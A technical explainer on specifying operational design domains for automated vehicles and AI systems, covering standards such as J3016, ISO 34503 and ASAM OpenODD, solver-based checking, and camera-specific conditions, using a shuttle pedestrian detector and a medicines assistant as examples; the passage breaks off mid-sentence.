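# Specifying the operational design domain of perception and language systems, finding its boundaries and measuring test coverage

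## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving. No carmaker expects its software to handle every road in all weather, so each has to state which roads and weather its software is designed for. Test engineers, regulators and customers, such as a city buying a shuttle, can then see which conditions the maker's claims cover.

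The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016. Engineers know J3016 mostly for its six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). It defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". Its examples include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Manufacturers may add other conditions that matter to their systems. Engineers have complained about the document's clarity for years, but Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, still call it the prevalent taxonomy.

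One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. If the vehicle leaves the base, it is outside its domain, even in daylight at 20 mph. Because all the conditions must hold together, SAE insists that a feature has one ODD with several variables rather than several ODDs. Commercial products have longer lists of conditions. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) summarises those for Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, a Level 3 system that drives while a human stands ready to take over: German motorways, heavy traffic, at least two lanes, no tunnels, visible lane markings and a speed of up to 60 km/h. The system hands driving back to the human in heavy rain, a snowstorm or heavy fog, or at a construction site.

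J3016 defines an ODD by the conditions a driving system is designed for and sets no performance requirement, so a vehicle can have a valid ODD and still drive badly inside it. SAE notes that a manufacturer may set the limits for business reasons rather than technical ones, such as revenue or how much risk it will accept. The limits can also allow brief exceptions. In one of SAE's examples, a motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where the paint has worn away, and it continues by using its map and the car in front. When the lines disappear again for longer, it asks the human to take over, though SAE does not specify how long a gap is acceptable.

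### The domain, the world and the scenario

People often use "ODD" to mean the place where the vehicle drives. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs, lists this as a typical misuse. ASAM is an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes standards for automotive data. The *operational domain* is the set of conditions that occur where the system may be used, whether or not anybody designed for them. Snow that falls on the military base belongs to the operational domain even if the ODD leaves it out.

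ISO 34503, the international standard on describing ODDs, defines two related terms. The *target operational domain* covers the real-world conditions that a system may meet where its owner deploys it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, points out that these may include conditions outside the ODD, so buyers need to compare the two. If a town has forty foggy mornings a year and its shuttle's ODD excludes fog, the town needs another plan for those mornings. The *current operational domain* covers the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, such as the road it is on and whether it is raining.

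A *scenario* adds behaviour to an operational design domain. In ASAM's example, the domain contains a divided single-lane road, a T-junction and passenger cars. A scenario also specifies what the cars do, such as one pulling out of the side road and the other braking late. A single domain allows any number of scenarios.

### The domain as a set

In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objects that J3016 does not define "operating condition" or "restriction", or relate the ODD to the operational domain. He uses elementary set theory to address these gaps.

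Start with *attributes*. An attribute is one named condition together with the values it can take. The organised list from which engineers pick their attributes is a *taxonomy*. In the small example from Shakeri's slides there are two attributes, road type R and time of day T:

- D(R) = {motorway, regional, rural}
- D(T) = {day, night}

The *product space* D(R) × D(T) contains every pair with one value from each list. With three road types and two times of day, it has six members: (motorway, day), (motorway, night), (regional, day), (regional, night), (rural, day) and (rural, night). The current operational domain of a car on a regional road in daylight is (regional, day).

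Now comes the *membership rule*, the logical condition that sorts each combination into inside or outside. Shakeri builds it from simple statements that compare an attribute with a value, such as R = motorway, and joins them with "and" and "not". Write Spec(c) for the truth value of the rule at combination c. Then

ODD = { c in the product space : Spec(c) = true }.

Suppose the designers of the car in the example rule out rural roads at night. Their rule is "not (R = rural and T = night)", and the ODD keeps five of the six combinations. If the rule were instead "R = motorway and T = day", the ODD would keep only one. Monitoring the ODD on the road means repeatedly evaluating the rule on the current combination as the car moves.

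Defining the ODD with a formal rule adds some precision. An attribute such as speed has infinitely many values, so nobody can list everything in the ODD, but a finite rule can define it. Writing the rule down also makes small errors easier to spot. Shakeri's prose example allows a vehicle to travel at "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula requires a speed below 60, which excludes a car doing exactly 60. Omissions are harder to handle. If the rule never mentions smoke, it is unclear whether a smoky road is inside the ODD. Shakeri adopts what he calls the permissive assumption, under which anything the rule leaves out may take any value. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, treats an unmentioned attribute as outside. The same text can therefore describe two very different domains, depending on the default.

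Shakeri also equates the operational domain with the product space, but the product space is only a model of the world, built from attributes that somebody thought of. It includes combinations that nobody has observed yet, whereas a collection of conditions from past drives, Shakeri warns, contains only the known ones. However, the product space cannot represent an attribute missing from the list. ASAM acknowledges that, in practice, no ODD definition will ever cover every attribute of the real world.

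### Two running examples

All the camera examples use a pedestrian detector on a low-speed shuttle that follows a fixed route. The detector marks each person in the image, and its specification uses five attributes.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Rain | none, light, heavy |
| Pedestrian distance | near, middle, far |
| Occlusion (how much of the person something hides) | none, partial |
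| Clothing contrast against the background | high, low |

The product space has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The membership rule, not (light = night and rain = heavy), excludes heavy rain at night. This removes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations and leaves 96 inside the domain.

Light and rain describe the whole scene, while distance, occlusion and contrast describe one pedestrian, so a picture with two people in it can contain two combinations of values. The rule depends only on light and rain, so no pedestrian can take the shuttle out of its domain. The other three attributes still matter a great deal for testing, because a detector that copes with near pedestrians in bright jackets may miss distant ones in grey. The choice of values can also exclude cases, much less visibly than the rule does. For example, a person completely hidden by a parked van has no combination, because "full"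 is not among the values of occlusion.

Operational design domains (ODDs) can also be defined for systems other than road vehicles. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes work by Rødseth and colleagues, who define an "operational envelope" for ships that also includes the capabilities of the human operators. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, including models that handle several kinds of input. It argues that most audits of algorithms examine general properties of a system but do not cover where and for what people will use it. An aviation authority, by contrast, approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

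The other running example of this more general kind is a text assistant that answers adults' questions, in two languages, about medicines sold without prescription. Its attributes include the age group of the person asking, the language of the question and the legal status of the product. The rule requires an adult, one of the two languages and a product sold without prescription. A mother who asks how much of a non-prescription fever syrup to give her four-year-old meets the age and product requirements. If she asks in one of the two languages, the rule allows her question, which the people who wrote it may or may not have intended.

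### Conditions in the rule, pixels and words in the model

Engineers write the membership rule in terms of conditions such as heavy rain, night or adult, but the model receives only raw data. The shuttle's detector gets an array of numbers, about six million for one colour picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the assistant gets a string of characters. Applying the rule to these inputs requires an *attribute recogniser*, a person or program that reads attribute values from an image, a recording or a text. Almost every difficulty in this subject involves the recogniser.

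Let x be an input, r(x) the combination that the recogniser outputs for it, and c the combination that really holds. An automatic check should compute Spec(c), but it can only compute Spec(r(x)). If the recogniser classifies heavy rain at night as light rain, the check lets the shuttle keep driving in conditions it wasn't designed for. If it classifies light rain at night as heavy rain, the shuttle stops unnecessarily. Confusing "near" with "middle" doesn't affect the membership check, because the rule ignores distance, but it makes any count of near pedestrians in the test data unreliable.

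Some attributes are easy to read. A clock and a rain sensor can indicate light and rain without using the image. Clothing contrast is harder to judge because the recogniser must first find the pedestrian, which is the task the detector may fail at. Human annotators can label contrast in test data, but there is no annotator on the moving shuttle. For the medicines assistant, the age of the person asking is usually not in the text. Even classifying the product takes some knowledge, since the same ingredient may be on open sale at a low strength and need a prescription at a higher one.

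Physical quantities have this problem too. Shakeri counts measuring the current operational domain among the open problems, including basic questions such as whether to treat an object on the road as a point or give it a radius, and how to protect the vehicle against measurement error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, adds a reason why more effort alone will not close the gap. Engineers mostly use learned models because they cannot fully specify the task. For example, they cannot define a pedestrian in pixels, so they train a detector instead.

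### Where the domain ends

"The boundary of the ODD" can mean at least three things. The *declared boundary* is the limit that the specification states. The *data boundary* is the limit of the region from which the developers drew their training or test data. The *performance boundary* is the limit of the region in which the system meets its requirement, such as detecting a minimum share of pedestrians.

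*A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, 2024) gives an example of how the performance boundary can limit the declared boundary. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to have a forward sensing range of at least 150 metres to drive at 130 km/h. In a driving simulator, a camera alone had a range of 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night, so either the specification has to exclude night or the car needs better sensors. Adding a lidar, which measures distance by laser, increased the night range to 193.4 metres, enough to meet the requirement.

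The numbers come from a simulated village scene, either in full sun or with no light source, so they don't show at what light level between those extremes the camera's range falls below 150 metres. Eichenseer and colleagues also write that the system "shall not operate at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h". Read literally, this forbids night driving at 130 km/h and at every lower speed, which is more than their measurement supports. The regulation sets a required range for each speed, so a slower car with the same camera might well qualify.

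A learned component adds a third boundary, the limits of its data. Suppose the shuttle's declared domain includes dry nights, but the developers stopped collecting pictures at dusk. The detector may still do well at night under street lamps and badly in heavy rain at dusk, even though it has seen many examples of the latter. The declared domain, the data and the conditions in which the detector works would then all have different boundaries. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* calls it a key challenge that the limits of a system's ODD do not always match the limits in the data that matter to its learned components.

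Testing has to establish how far a system meets its requirement inside the declared boundary. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that no one can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Two properties of test data are easy to confuse. *Completeness* is the degree to which the data contain every relevant condition or combination of conditions, so one picture from each of the shuttle's 96 combinations would be complete. (ASAM uses the word differently, to mean that a specification places every attribute of its taxonomy inside or outside the domain.) *Representativeness* is the degree to which the data follow the frequencies expected in use. If the shuttle runs mostly on dry days, those 96 pictures represent its use very poorly. Ten thousand pictures from an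 ordinary week would represent it well, but might include no partly hidden pedestrian in heavy rain at dusk.

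## Languages for writing down an operational design domain

A specification language adds a grammar to the names that a taxonomy gives to conditions, such as rainfall or number of lanes. An engineer can then write "no motorways in the rain", and a program can work out which situations that excludes.

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out the British taxonomy, known as PAS 1883. It divides conditions into scenery (whatever doesn't move), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (the traffic and the vehicle itself). It then subdivides them, for example from weather to rainfall to light rain. By design, it does not specify a format for writing an ODD.

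A checklist of approved conditions can't express how conditions depend on each other. Khastgir's annex shows this by describing one domain both as a checklist and in sentences. The checklist has a row for each attribute, and the row for motorways reads "Yes". The sentences also exclude motorways in rainfall, an exception the checklist has no row for.

Sentences can also lose information. The annex describes Capri, an automated-vehicle trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park where, as in the shuttle example, the vehicle shares its space with pedestrians. Capri's checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but its sentences allow both without a depth limit.

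ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) goes further than PAS 1883 by setting requirements for the definition format as well as the taxonomy, but it doesn't provide a machine-readable format. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) points out that such standards typically rely on natural language and offer no standard way to exchange a specification between tools.

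### ASAM OpenODD

ASAM wrote OpenODD to fill this gap. Shakeri (2024) notes that OpenODD is meant only as a language and format for using a taxonomy, not as another taxonomy. ASAM held a webinar on the OpenODD concept paper in November 2021 and began the project to turn it into a standard in August 2022. It released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025).

Version 1.0.0 centres on a data model drawn in UML, a common notation for software diagrams. The model defines how taxonomies and rules fit together, regardless of file format. Engineers write the rules as modules, each of which includes or excludes particular conditions. Cognisarc's *OpenODD DSL Documentation*, which describes an editor built to follow the standard, lists similar elements: sets of named values, quantities with units, and modules made of logical conditions.

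The same specification can be written in YAML, a plain-text format that shows structure by indentation; as a table, such as a spreadsheet; or in ASAM's OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing driving scenarios to a simulator. ASAM designed the model so that tools can translate between these forms, which lets a safety manager read a spreadsheet while the simulator reads the scenario language. The spreadsheet has to include the rules as well as the attributes, or it will lose the same dependencies that Khastgir's checklist loses.

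The concept paper explains the reasons for individual constructs. It groups its requirements into clusters (thirteen according to the text, fifteen according to the table) and presents two syntaxes without choosing between them. One borrows from OpenSCENARIO and writes restrictions as constraints, so the shuttle's rule is `keep(light == night => rain != heavy)`, where the arrow means "if … then". The other uses keywords, and the rule becomes `UNSUITABLE rain.heavy WHEN light.night`.

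### Defaults, conditions, units and probabilities

In the concept paper, whoever writes a specification chooses whether unmentioned conditions fall inside the domain (permissive mode) or outside it (restrictive mode). A blank specification therefore allows everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode.

ASAM recommends the restrictive mode for a specification as a whole. It quotes an argument from a British study that nobody is likely to have designed a system specifically for a feature they didn't foresee. The drawback is that if an engineer forgets to mention weather, the vehicle isn't allowed to drive in any weather. The same omission in permissive mode is worse, because it allows the vehicle to drive in a blizzard.

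Engineers can also allow too much by naming a broad category. In ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of ISO 34503, allowing an attribute also allows everything below it in the taxonomy. A designer whose system can handle only light rain has to write "light rain", because "rainfall" would include heavy rain.

Conditional statements handle dependencies. In one of ASAM's examples, a system may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. As a rule, this is

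speed ≤ 80 and (if fog is heavy, then speed ≤ 40).

The part in brackets is false only when fog is heavy and speed is above 40, so it has no effect on a clear day.

Units are easy to get wrong, even in standards. Khastgir's sample domain allows curves with a "radius of curvature" of up to 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. Presumably it means a curvature of up to 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 metres. PAS 1883 gives an example of a vehicle limited to 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain, but the same example in the ISO draft has 70 and 40 km/h. The concept paper requires units for every number except pure ratios.

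Because no taxonomy suits everyone, ASAM lets authors add their own conditions, using the `ADDCOND` statement in its keyword syntax. One of its examples adds a condition called `too_cold`. The accompanying text and the first syntax define it as below 20 °C, but the second syntax defines it as below −20 °C. A reader cannot tell from the name alone which definition applies.

ASAM also requires a binary boundary, so every situation has to be either inside or outside. This is awkward for rare events. People do occasionally walk on motorways, but if a motorway system's domain excluded all pedestrians, the car would leave its domain whenever it saw one. The concept paper therefore offers an optional qualifier. The statement `SUITABLE Freeway EXCEPT WHEN Pedestrian@P8` is true when

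Freeway and (no Pedestrian or P8).

P8 holds where pedestrians appear less than once in 10⁸ hours. This rate comes from outside statistics, not from the car's sensors, so spotting a pedestrian on a qualifying road doesn't put the car outside its domain. The software has to handle the encounter. (An earlier sentence in the paper defines `Pedestrian@P8` the other way round, which would exclude exactly the roads that the qualifier should let in.)

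A road is still either inside the domain or outside it, and the probability only affects which roads qualify. Evidence for such a low rate would be hard to gather, because a fleet of ten thousand cars would have to drive non-stop for more than a year before it could expect a single encounter.

### The specification as a query

In 2021, Irvine and colleagues published a human-readable language for ODDs in the first part of *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language*. In the second part, Schwalb and colleagues extended it with semantics based on SQL, the standard language for querying databases (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, *VeriODD*, 2025).

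ASAM's concept paper uses the same idea for its keyword syntax. The product space can be pictured as a table with a row for every situation and a column for every attribute. The specification acts as the WHERE clause of a query that returns the rows inside the ODD.

Take the shuttle. Suppose its engineers work from a taxonomy that also lists fog, as something either present or absent, but nobody writes a statement about fog. In ASAM's keywords, their specification might be:

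```
INCLUDE shuttle_taxonomy
MODE Restrictive
SUITABLE light
SUITABLE rain
SUITABLE pedestrian_distance
SUITABLE occlusion
SUITABLE clothing_contrast
UNSUITABLE rain.heavy WHEN light.night
```

An attribute without a value stands for all its values, so the first five `SUITABLE` and `UNSUITABLE` lines allow everything, and the last one takes away heavy rain at night. The equivalent query is:

```
SELECT * FROM situations
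WHERE NOT (light = 'night' AND rain = 'heavy')
  AND fog = FALSE
```

The engineers never wrote the condition on fog. It comes from the restrictive default, and it disappears if they change the mode to permissive. Here are three situations, each with a pedestrian at any distance:

| Situation | Night and heavy rain together? | Fog? | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, heavy rain, no fog | no | no | inside | inside |
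| Night, heavy rain, no fog | yes | no | outside | outside |
| Day, no rain, fog | no | yes | outside | inside |

Only the foggy day's status depends on the default, but that day represents many situations. With fog included, the product space has 216 combinations, of which the permissive version contains 192 and the restrictive version 96. Changing one word in the second line, from permissive to restrictive, therefore halves the domain.

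To find out why a situation is outside the ODD, ASAM suggests comparing it with the specification one attribute at a time. This wouldn't find the cause for the rainy night, because the specification allows night and heavy rain separately but not together.

Engineers can run the same query on a table of recorded drives to find the recordings that belong to the domain. The table of all possible situations exists only in theory, because an attribute such as speed gives it infinitely many rows.

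### What a solver adds

A satisfiability solver makes it possible to answer questions about all those rows without listing them. It takes a set of formulas and looks for values that make all of them true. It returns SAT if it finds such values and UNSAT if it proves that none exist. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers can also handle numbers and text, and they share an input format called SMT-LIB.

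Few people would want to write SMT-LIB by hand, so Rafie and colleagues built VeriODD, a tool that translates YAML specifications into it and runs a solver called Z3. Their example is a parking assistant with a specification in three modules:

- supported = (parking lot length > 12 m) and (curve)
- unsupported = (surface is puddle or snow-covered) and (location is on the shoulder or partly on the vehicle's lane)
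- domain = supported and not unsupported

The car reports a length of 13, a curve, a snow-covered surface and a location on the shoulder. Since 13 is more than 12 and there is a curve, "supported" is true. The surface and the location both match the second module, so "unsupported" is also true. The domain is then "true and not true", which is false. VeriODD gives Z3 the car's values together with the claim that the domain module is true, and Z3 returns UNSAT, which means the car is outside its ODD.

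Every value here is known, so a few lines of ordinary code could evaluate the rule without a solver. A solver is more useful when a value is missing. If the road surface is unknown, Z3 can pick any surface, and it returns SAT because a dry one would put the car inside the domain. This result shows only that the car *could* be inside.

To prove that the car must be inside, one has to check the opposite: whether any situation fits the known values but violates the rule. Only an UNSAT result would prove that the car is inside. Here Z3 would find such a situation, a puddle, so the correct verdict is "undecided". It would therefore be a mistake for a program to treat every SAT result as permission to operate.

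VeriODD can also check a specification on its own, without any current situation. UNSAT then means that the rules contradict each other and no situation at all is inside. SAT means only that the domain isn't empty, which is a low bar. ASAM's example of driving in fog shows why. In the keyword syntax, the paper writes it roughly as:

- speeds above 40 km/h are unsuitable in heavy fog
- speeds up to 40 km/h are suitable except in heavy fog

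The second line should have allowed slow driving in fog but excludes it, so together the two lines rule out every speed in heavy fog. The basic consistency check would still return SAT, because the specification can be satisfied in clear weather. To find the error, an engineer has to add "fog is heavy" to the formulas and run Z3 again, which would return UNSAT. It makes sense to repeat the check for each condition the designers expect the domain to contain.

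The same logic can compare two domains, A and B. The solver searches for a situation that satisfies A and not B. If the result is UNSAT, everything in A is also in B. If it is SAT, the solver can supply a situation that is in A but not in B. For ASAM's two definitions of `too_cold`, a possible example is 0 °C, which is below 20 but not below −20.

A solver would help a town that is buying a shuttle. ASAM compares a city's requirements with a vehicle's ODD without using one. The city expects fog, snow, dense traffic and cyclists, and the vehicle's ODD includes none of them, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself there. Given the query "city and not vehicle", a solver could return a snowy street as an example of conditions the vehicle's ODD doesn't cover.

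The comparison works only if both descriptions define each attribute the same way. In ASAM's example, the city's figure of up to 60 km/h is the speed of surrounding traffic, while the vehicle's figure of up to 50 km/h is its own speed. The vehicle can still be suitable if it copes with the faster traffic around it. A solver that treated the two figures as one variable would report a mismatch that doesn't exist.

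Rafie and colleagues implemented the consistency and membership checks but report no comparison of two domains. They wrote 145 tests that compare VeriODD's output with the expected output. These tests can catch errors in the translation, but not a specification that is itself wrong. They also tried the tool on carmakers' documents, which they can't share, and report that it worked as intended.

To measure speed, they checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against two domains, one with six variables and the other with 1,000. The total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, as one would expect when each situation gets a fresh solver. These tests don't show what happens when the rules become more complicated. Full alignment with the OpenODD YAML format is still future work.

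### Types and traceability

A solver can miss mistakes in well-formed input. VeriODD's SMT-LIB output declares the road surface as free text, so if a car reported "snow covered" with a space, it wouldn't match "snow_covered". The "unsupported" condition would then be false, and the car would count as inside its domain, unless VeriODD had already rejected the spelling when reading the YAML. The SMT-LIB output also drops units. The YAML specification's "> 12 m" becomes "> 12", so a length given in centimetres would pass at anything over 12 cm.

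Types can prevent some of this. A type defines which values an attribute may take, and the software rejects anything else. Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a set of templates in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. In their templates, the direction of travel must be either right-hand or left-hand, and there is no default, so an engineer who leaves it out gets an error. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2. A specification made from a template may change existing attributes but not add new ones, so a misspelt attribute name should also cause an error.

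Type checking also misses some problems in Skoglund and colleagues' example. Lane width defaults to 2.7, so a specification can contain a plausible lane width that nobody chose. They recommend setting the safety-critical values explicitly. Their sample domain gives a lane width of 2.8 but doesn't indicate whether wider lanes are also acceptable. The OpenODD concept paper warns that fixing an attribute to one exact value rarely makes sense in an ODD, which normally needs a range. The speed limits in the templates are also plain numbers without units.

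The other aim of the Pkl work is traceability, the ability to follow a requirement back to its origin and forward to the tests that check it. Skoglund and colleagues take their criteria from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. Each requirement should have a unique identifier, a status, an owner and links in both directions. Pkl helps because changing a value creates a new one and leaves the original intact. Teams can also share templates instead of copying them, and can specify which version of Pkl a template needs. They should still record the reasons for a change, and who approved it, in a version control system.

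Skoglund and colleagues support only restrictive specifications and argue that default values could imitate permissive ones. Pkl can export its specifications as JSON or YAML, so a team could in principle check the types in Pkl and the logic with a solver. The team would need a converter, since VeriODD expects its own YAML structure.

### Heavy rain, and conditions missing from the list

"Heavy rain" is a good test for any of these languages. Khastgir suggests the following classes, and lets users choose others:

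| Class | Rate in mm/h |
|---|---|
| Light | below 2.5 |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 7.6 |
| Heavy | 7.6 to 50 |
| Violent | 50 to 100 |
| Cloudburst | above 100 |

This scheme treats violent rain and heavy rain as separate classes, so if the shuttle's engineers adopted it and kept their rule, "no heavy rain at night", the shuttle could drive at night in violent rain. The restrictive default wouldn't prevent this, because the line `SUITABLE rain` allows every class of rain that no other line excludes.

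The OpenODD concept paper defines heavy rain in more than one way. Its parameter list starts heavy rain at 7.6 mm/h with no upper limit, but one of its syntax examples defines it as more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Another example defines light rain as less than 5 mm/h with drops smaller than 1 mm. Under the definitions in these two examples, rain at 6 mm/h with drops smaller than 1 mm is neither heavy nor light. A solver can find this kind of gap if someone queries it for rain that belongs to no class.

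A numerical limit with a unit can still be ambiguous. PAS 1883 requires authors to state the time and area over which they average rainfall, and these choices can change whether a vehicle is inside its domain. Suppose it rains at 30 mm/h for two minutes and then stops for eight. Averaged over one minute, the burst counts as heavy rain. Averaged over all ten minutes, the rate is 30 × 2 / 10 = 6 mm/h, which is moderate. At night, the shuttle would be outside its domain using the one-minute average and inside it using the ten-minute average. Capri's limit of 10 mm/h has no stated averaging time, even though it appears in the annex to PAS 1883.

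The ISO draft requires an objective measurement for every attribute. It also allows limits that involve time, such as "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall". A rule that uses only current values can't check this limit unless the taxonomy adds another attribute, such as the number of minutes since the heavy rain began.

Conditions missing from the taxonomy are harder for a reviewer to notice than vague terms, which appear in the specification. According to the concept paper, a missing condition is outside the ODD in both modes. If somebody later adds it to the taxonomy, it stays outside a restrictive ODD but becomes part of a permissive one, even though nobody has edited the specification. A carmaker that updates a shared taxonomy could therefore enlarge the domain of every vehicle with a permissive ODD.

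Even the restrictive verdict gives limited protection, because the software can't apply it to a condition it can't record. Suppose the shuttle's taxonomy doesn't include smoke, and a fire starts near the route on a dry day. By the written definition, the shuttle is now outside its ODD. But its software has no attribute for smoke, so it evaluates the situation as "day, no rain, no fog" and returns "inside".

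ASAM replies that completeness only makes sense relative to a chosen reference, such as the taxonomy, and that the default mode applies to any attribute in that reference that the author leaves out.

This definition is reasonable, but it makes completeness very easy to achieve. A blank specification with a default and a taxonomy is already complete, even though nobody has thought about any conditions. The concept paper's chapter on metrics more usefully suggests counting the attributes that a specification neither allows nor excludes explicitly. In the shuttle's specification, fog is the only such attribute out of six.

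Such a count cannot reveal an attribute that the taxonomy lacks. The medicines assistant's taxonomy, for example, includes the age group of the person asking, but not the age of the person who will take the medicine. Its specification can include every attribute in the taxonomy, have correct types and pass a solver's consistency check, and still allow the mother's question about her four-year-old. ASAM also suggests measuring completeness against external references, such as labelled recordings from the target market. For the assistant, that would mean reading a sample of real questions, which would soon turn up parents asking on behalf of their children.

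## What a specification for camera and other sensor inputs must express

Suppose the shuttle takes two pictures within a minute of each other on a dry January morning. It takes the first while heading north, and a woman in a dark coat stands out against a pale wall. It takes the second after turning east, into low sun. A man stands at the same distance, in an equally dark coat against an equally pale wall, but glare has turned most of the frame white and nobody could find him in it.

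The shuttle's specification assigns both pictures the same values: day, no rain, middle distance, no occlusion, high contrast. Both are inside the domain, and a tester counting combinations of values would record two examples of the same condition. The value "high contrast" is also debatable, because it is correct for the coat and the wall but wrong for the pixels, and the taxonomy doesn't specify which one the attribute describes.

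The angle between the sun and the camera changed, so the specification has to describe the state of the sensor as well as the world. Adding the sun's height to the taxonomy wouldn't help, because it was the same both times. The sensor's state also includes its exposure settings and any dirt on the lens. A smear of road salt can spread sunlight across a frame that would have been mostly legible through a clean lens.

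An engineer could specify glare by its effect on the image, for example by excluding any picture in which more than a fifth of the pixels have the maximum brightness. This rule covers low sun, headlights, reflections from shop windows and causes that nobody thought to list. But the specification still needs the conditions that cause glare, because an operator planning tomorrow's service can look up the position of the sun but can't know in advance how many pixels will be white.

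A white patch on the left of the frame is harmless if the only pedestrian is on the right, so the specification has to describe glare for each pedestrian, as it already does distance and occlusion. It needs each pedestrian's size in the picture too. In a simple camera model, a person of height H at distance d appears

h = f × H / d

pixels tall, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, someone 1.7 metres tall takes up 170 pixels at 10 metres and 34 at 50 metres. A wider lens with f = 500 halves both numbers, so "middle distance" can describe very different pictures on two shuttles with different cameras.

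The specification must also express how long a condition lasts, which a single frame cannot show. A flash of sun between two buildings may spoil one frame, while driving towards the sun on a long straight road may spoil every frame for a minute. At 15 km/h, the shuttle covers about four metres during each second without a usable image.

### Scenes as programs

In *Scenic* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues describe a language for writing scenes as short programs. One for the shuttle might look like this, with `ego` as the vehicle that carries the camera:

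```
param weather = 'CLEAR'
ego = Car on road
person = Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
require not (person in intersection)
```

Each run of the program places the car at a random point on the road and the pedestrian 4 to 10 metres ahead, and discards the scene if the pedestrian is in an intersection. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over scenes. A simulator turns each scene into a picture.

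Scenic is strongest on geometry. It can place one car behind another as seen from the camera, or turn a car so that its left side faces the camera. But Fremont and colleagues write that weather and time are parameters that "have no semantics in Scenic". The simulator determines what `'CLEAR'` looks like, so if it doesn't model glare in the lens, no Scenic program can produce the January picture.

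Fremont and colleagues tested a car detector on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 85.7% in sunny scenes at noon and 72.8% in rainy scenes at midnight. Its recall, the share of cars present that it found, hardly changed (94.3% and 92.8%). Because the two test sets differ in both time and weather, we can't tell from these figures whether darkness or rain lowered precision.

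A few lines of Scenic can describe scenes in which one car partly hides another. When Fremont and colleagues replaced 5% of a training set with such scenes, average precision on them rose from a mean of 62.8% to 68.9% across eight training runs, and results on ordinary scenes stayed the same. Results varied by several points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Asking whether a real picture fits a program

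A failure in a simulator may come from the simulator's graphics. Checking this requires real pictures of the same situation. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) search for such pictures using a Scenic program as the query.

Their method works on labels that list each object's type, position and heading, not on pixels. A label matches a program if the program has a nonzero probability of generating it. The algorithm pairs each object in the program with a different object in the label, then uses an SMT solver to check one feature at a time. For example, it checks whether the camera car could be at its labelled position, then whether it could have its labelled heading given that position, and then whether the pedestrian could be where the label puts them. If a check fails, the algorithm tries another pairing.

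Kim and colleagues ran five queries on 700 pictures from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and asked three people to do the same searches by eye. The algorithm returned every picture that all three people had chosen. For pedestrians in an intersection, it returned 58 pictures, while the people found 42. Of the 16 extra pictures, eight were correct matches that the people had overlooked, and eight were errors because the labels placed pedestrians in the intersection when the pictures showed them on the pavement nearby.

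The definition of a match is generous in ways that suit a search but would be risky in a membership rule:

- Only features that appear in both the program and the label count. If the program asks for rain and the labels don't record weather, the query returns dry pictures too.
- Extra objects don't count. A program with one pedestrian matches a picture of a crowd, unless the user asks for an exact match.
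- A probability above zero is a very weak condition. If a program draws a distance from a normal distribution centred on 2 metres, then 50 metres also has a density above zero and, read literally, matches.

Labels could identify some cases of glare. Kim and colleagues point out that the time of day determines where the sun is, so a label with the time and the car's heading would let an engineer exclude driving towards low sun. That label would not distinguish a clean lens from a salty one. A query on labels also returns lidar and radar data from the same moment. The lidar scan from the January morning may be usable, so a condition about glare has to name the sensor it applies to.

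### Relations between objects

A scene graph represents a picture as a network, with a point for each object and a labelled arrow for each relation. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, write the arrows as triples:

(ego, in, lane1), (lane2, left of, lane1), (car17, in, lane2)

By following the triples from `ego`, a program can work out that car 17 is in the lane to the left.

Woodlief, Toledo, Elbaum and Dwyer have done much of the work on driving rules over such graphs. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) formalises spatial properties in a similar way. It cites their scene-graph generator for the CARLA simulator and their *Scene Flow Specifications*, which add rules about time. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) applies scene graphs to recordings from vehicle-mounted cameras.

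Graphs make it possible to write rules about every object of a kind, which a single row of attribute values can't do. For the shuttle, a rule might be:

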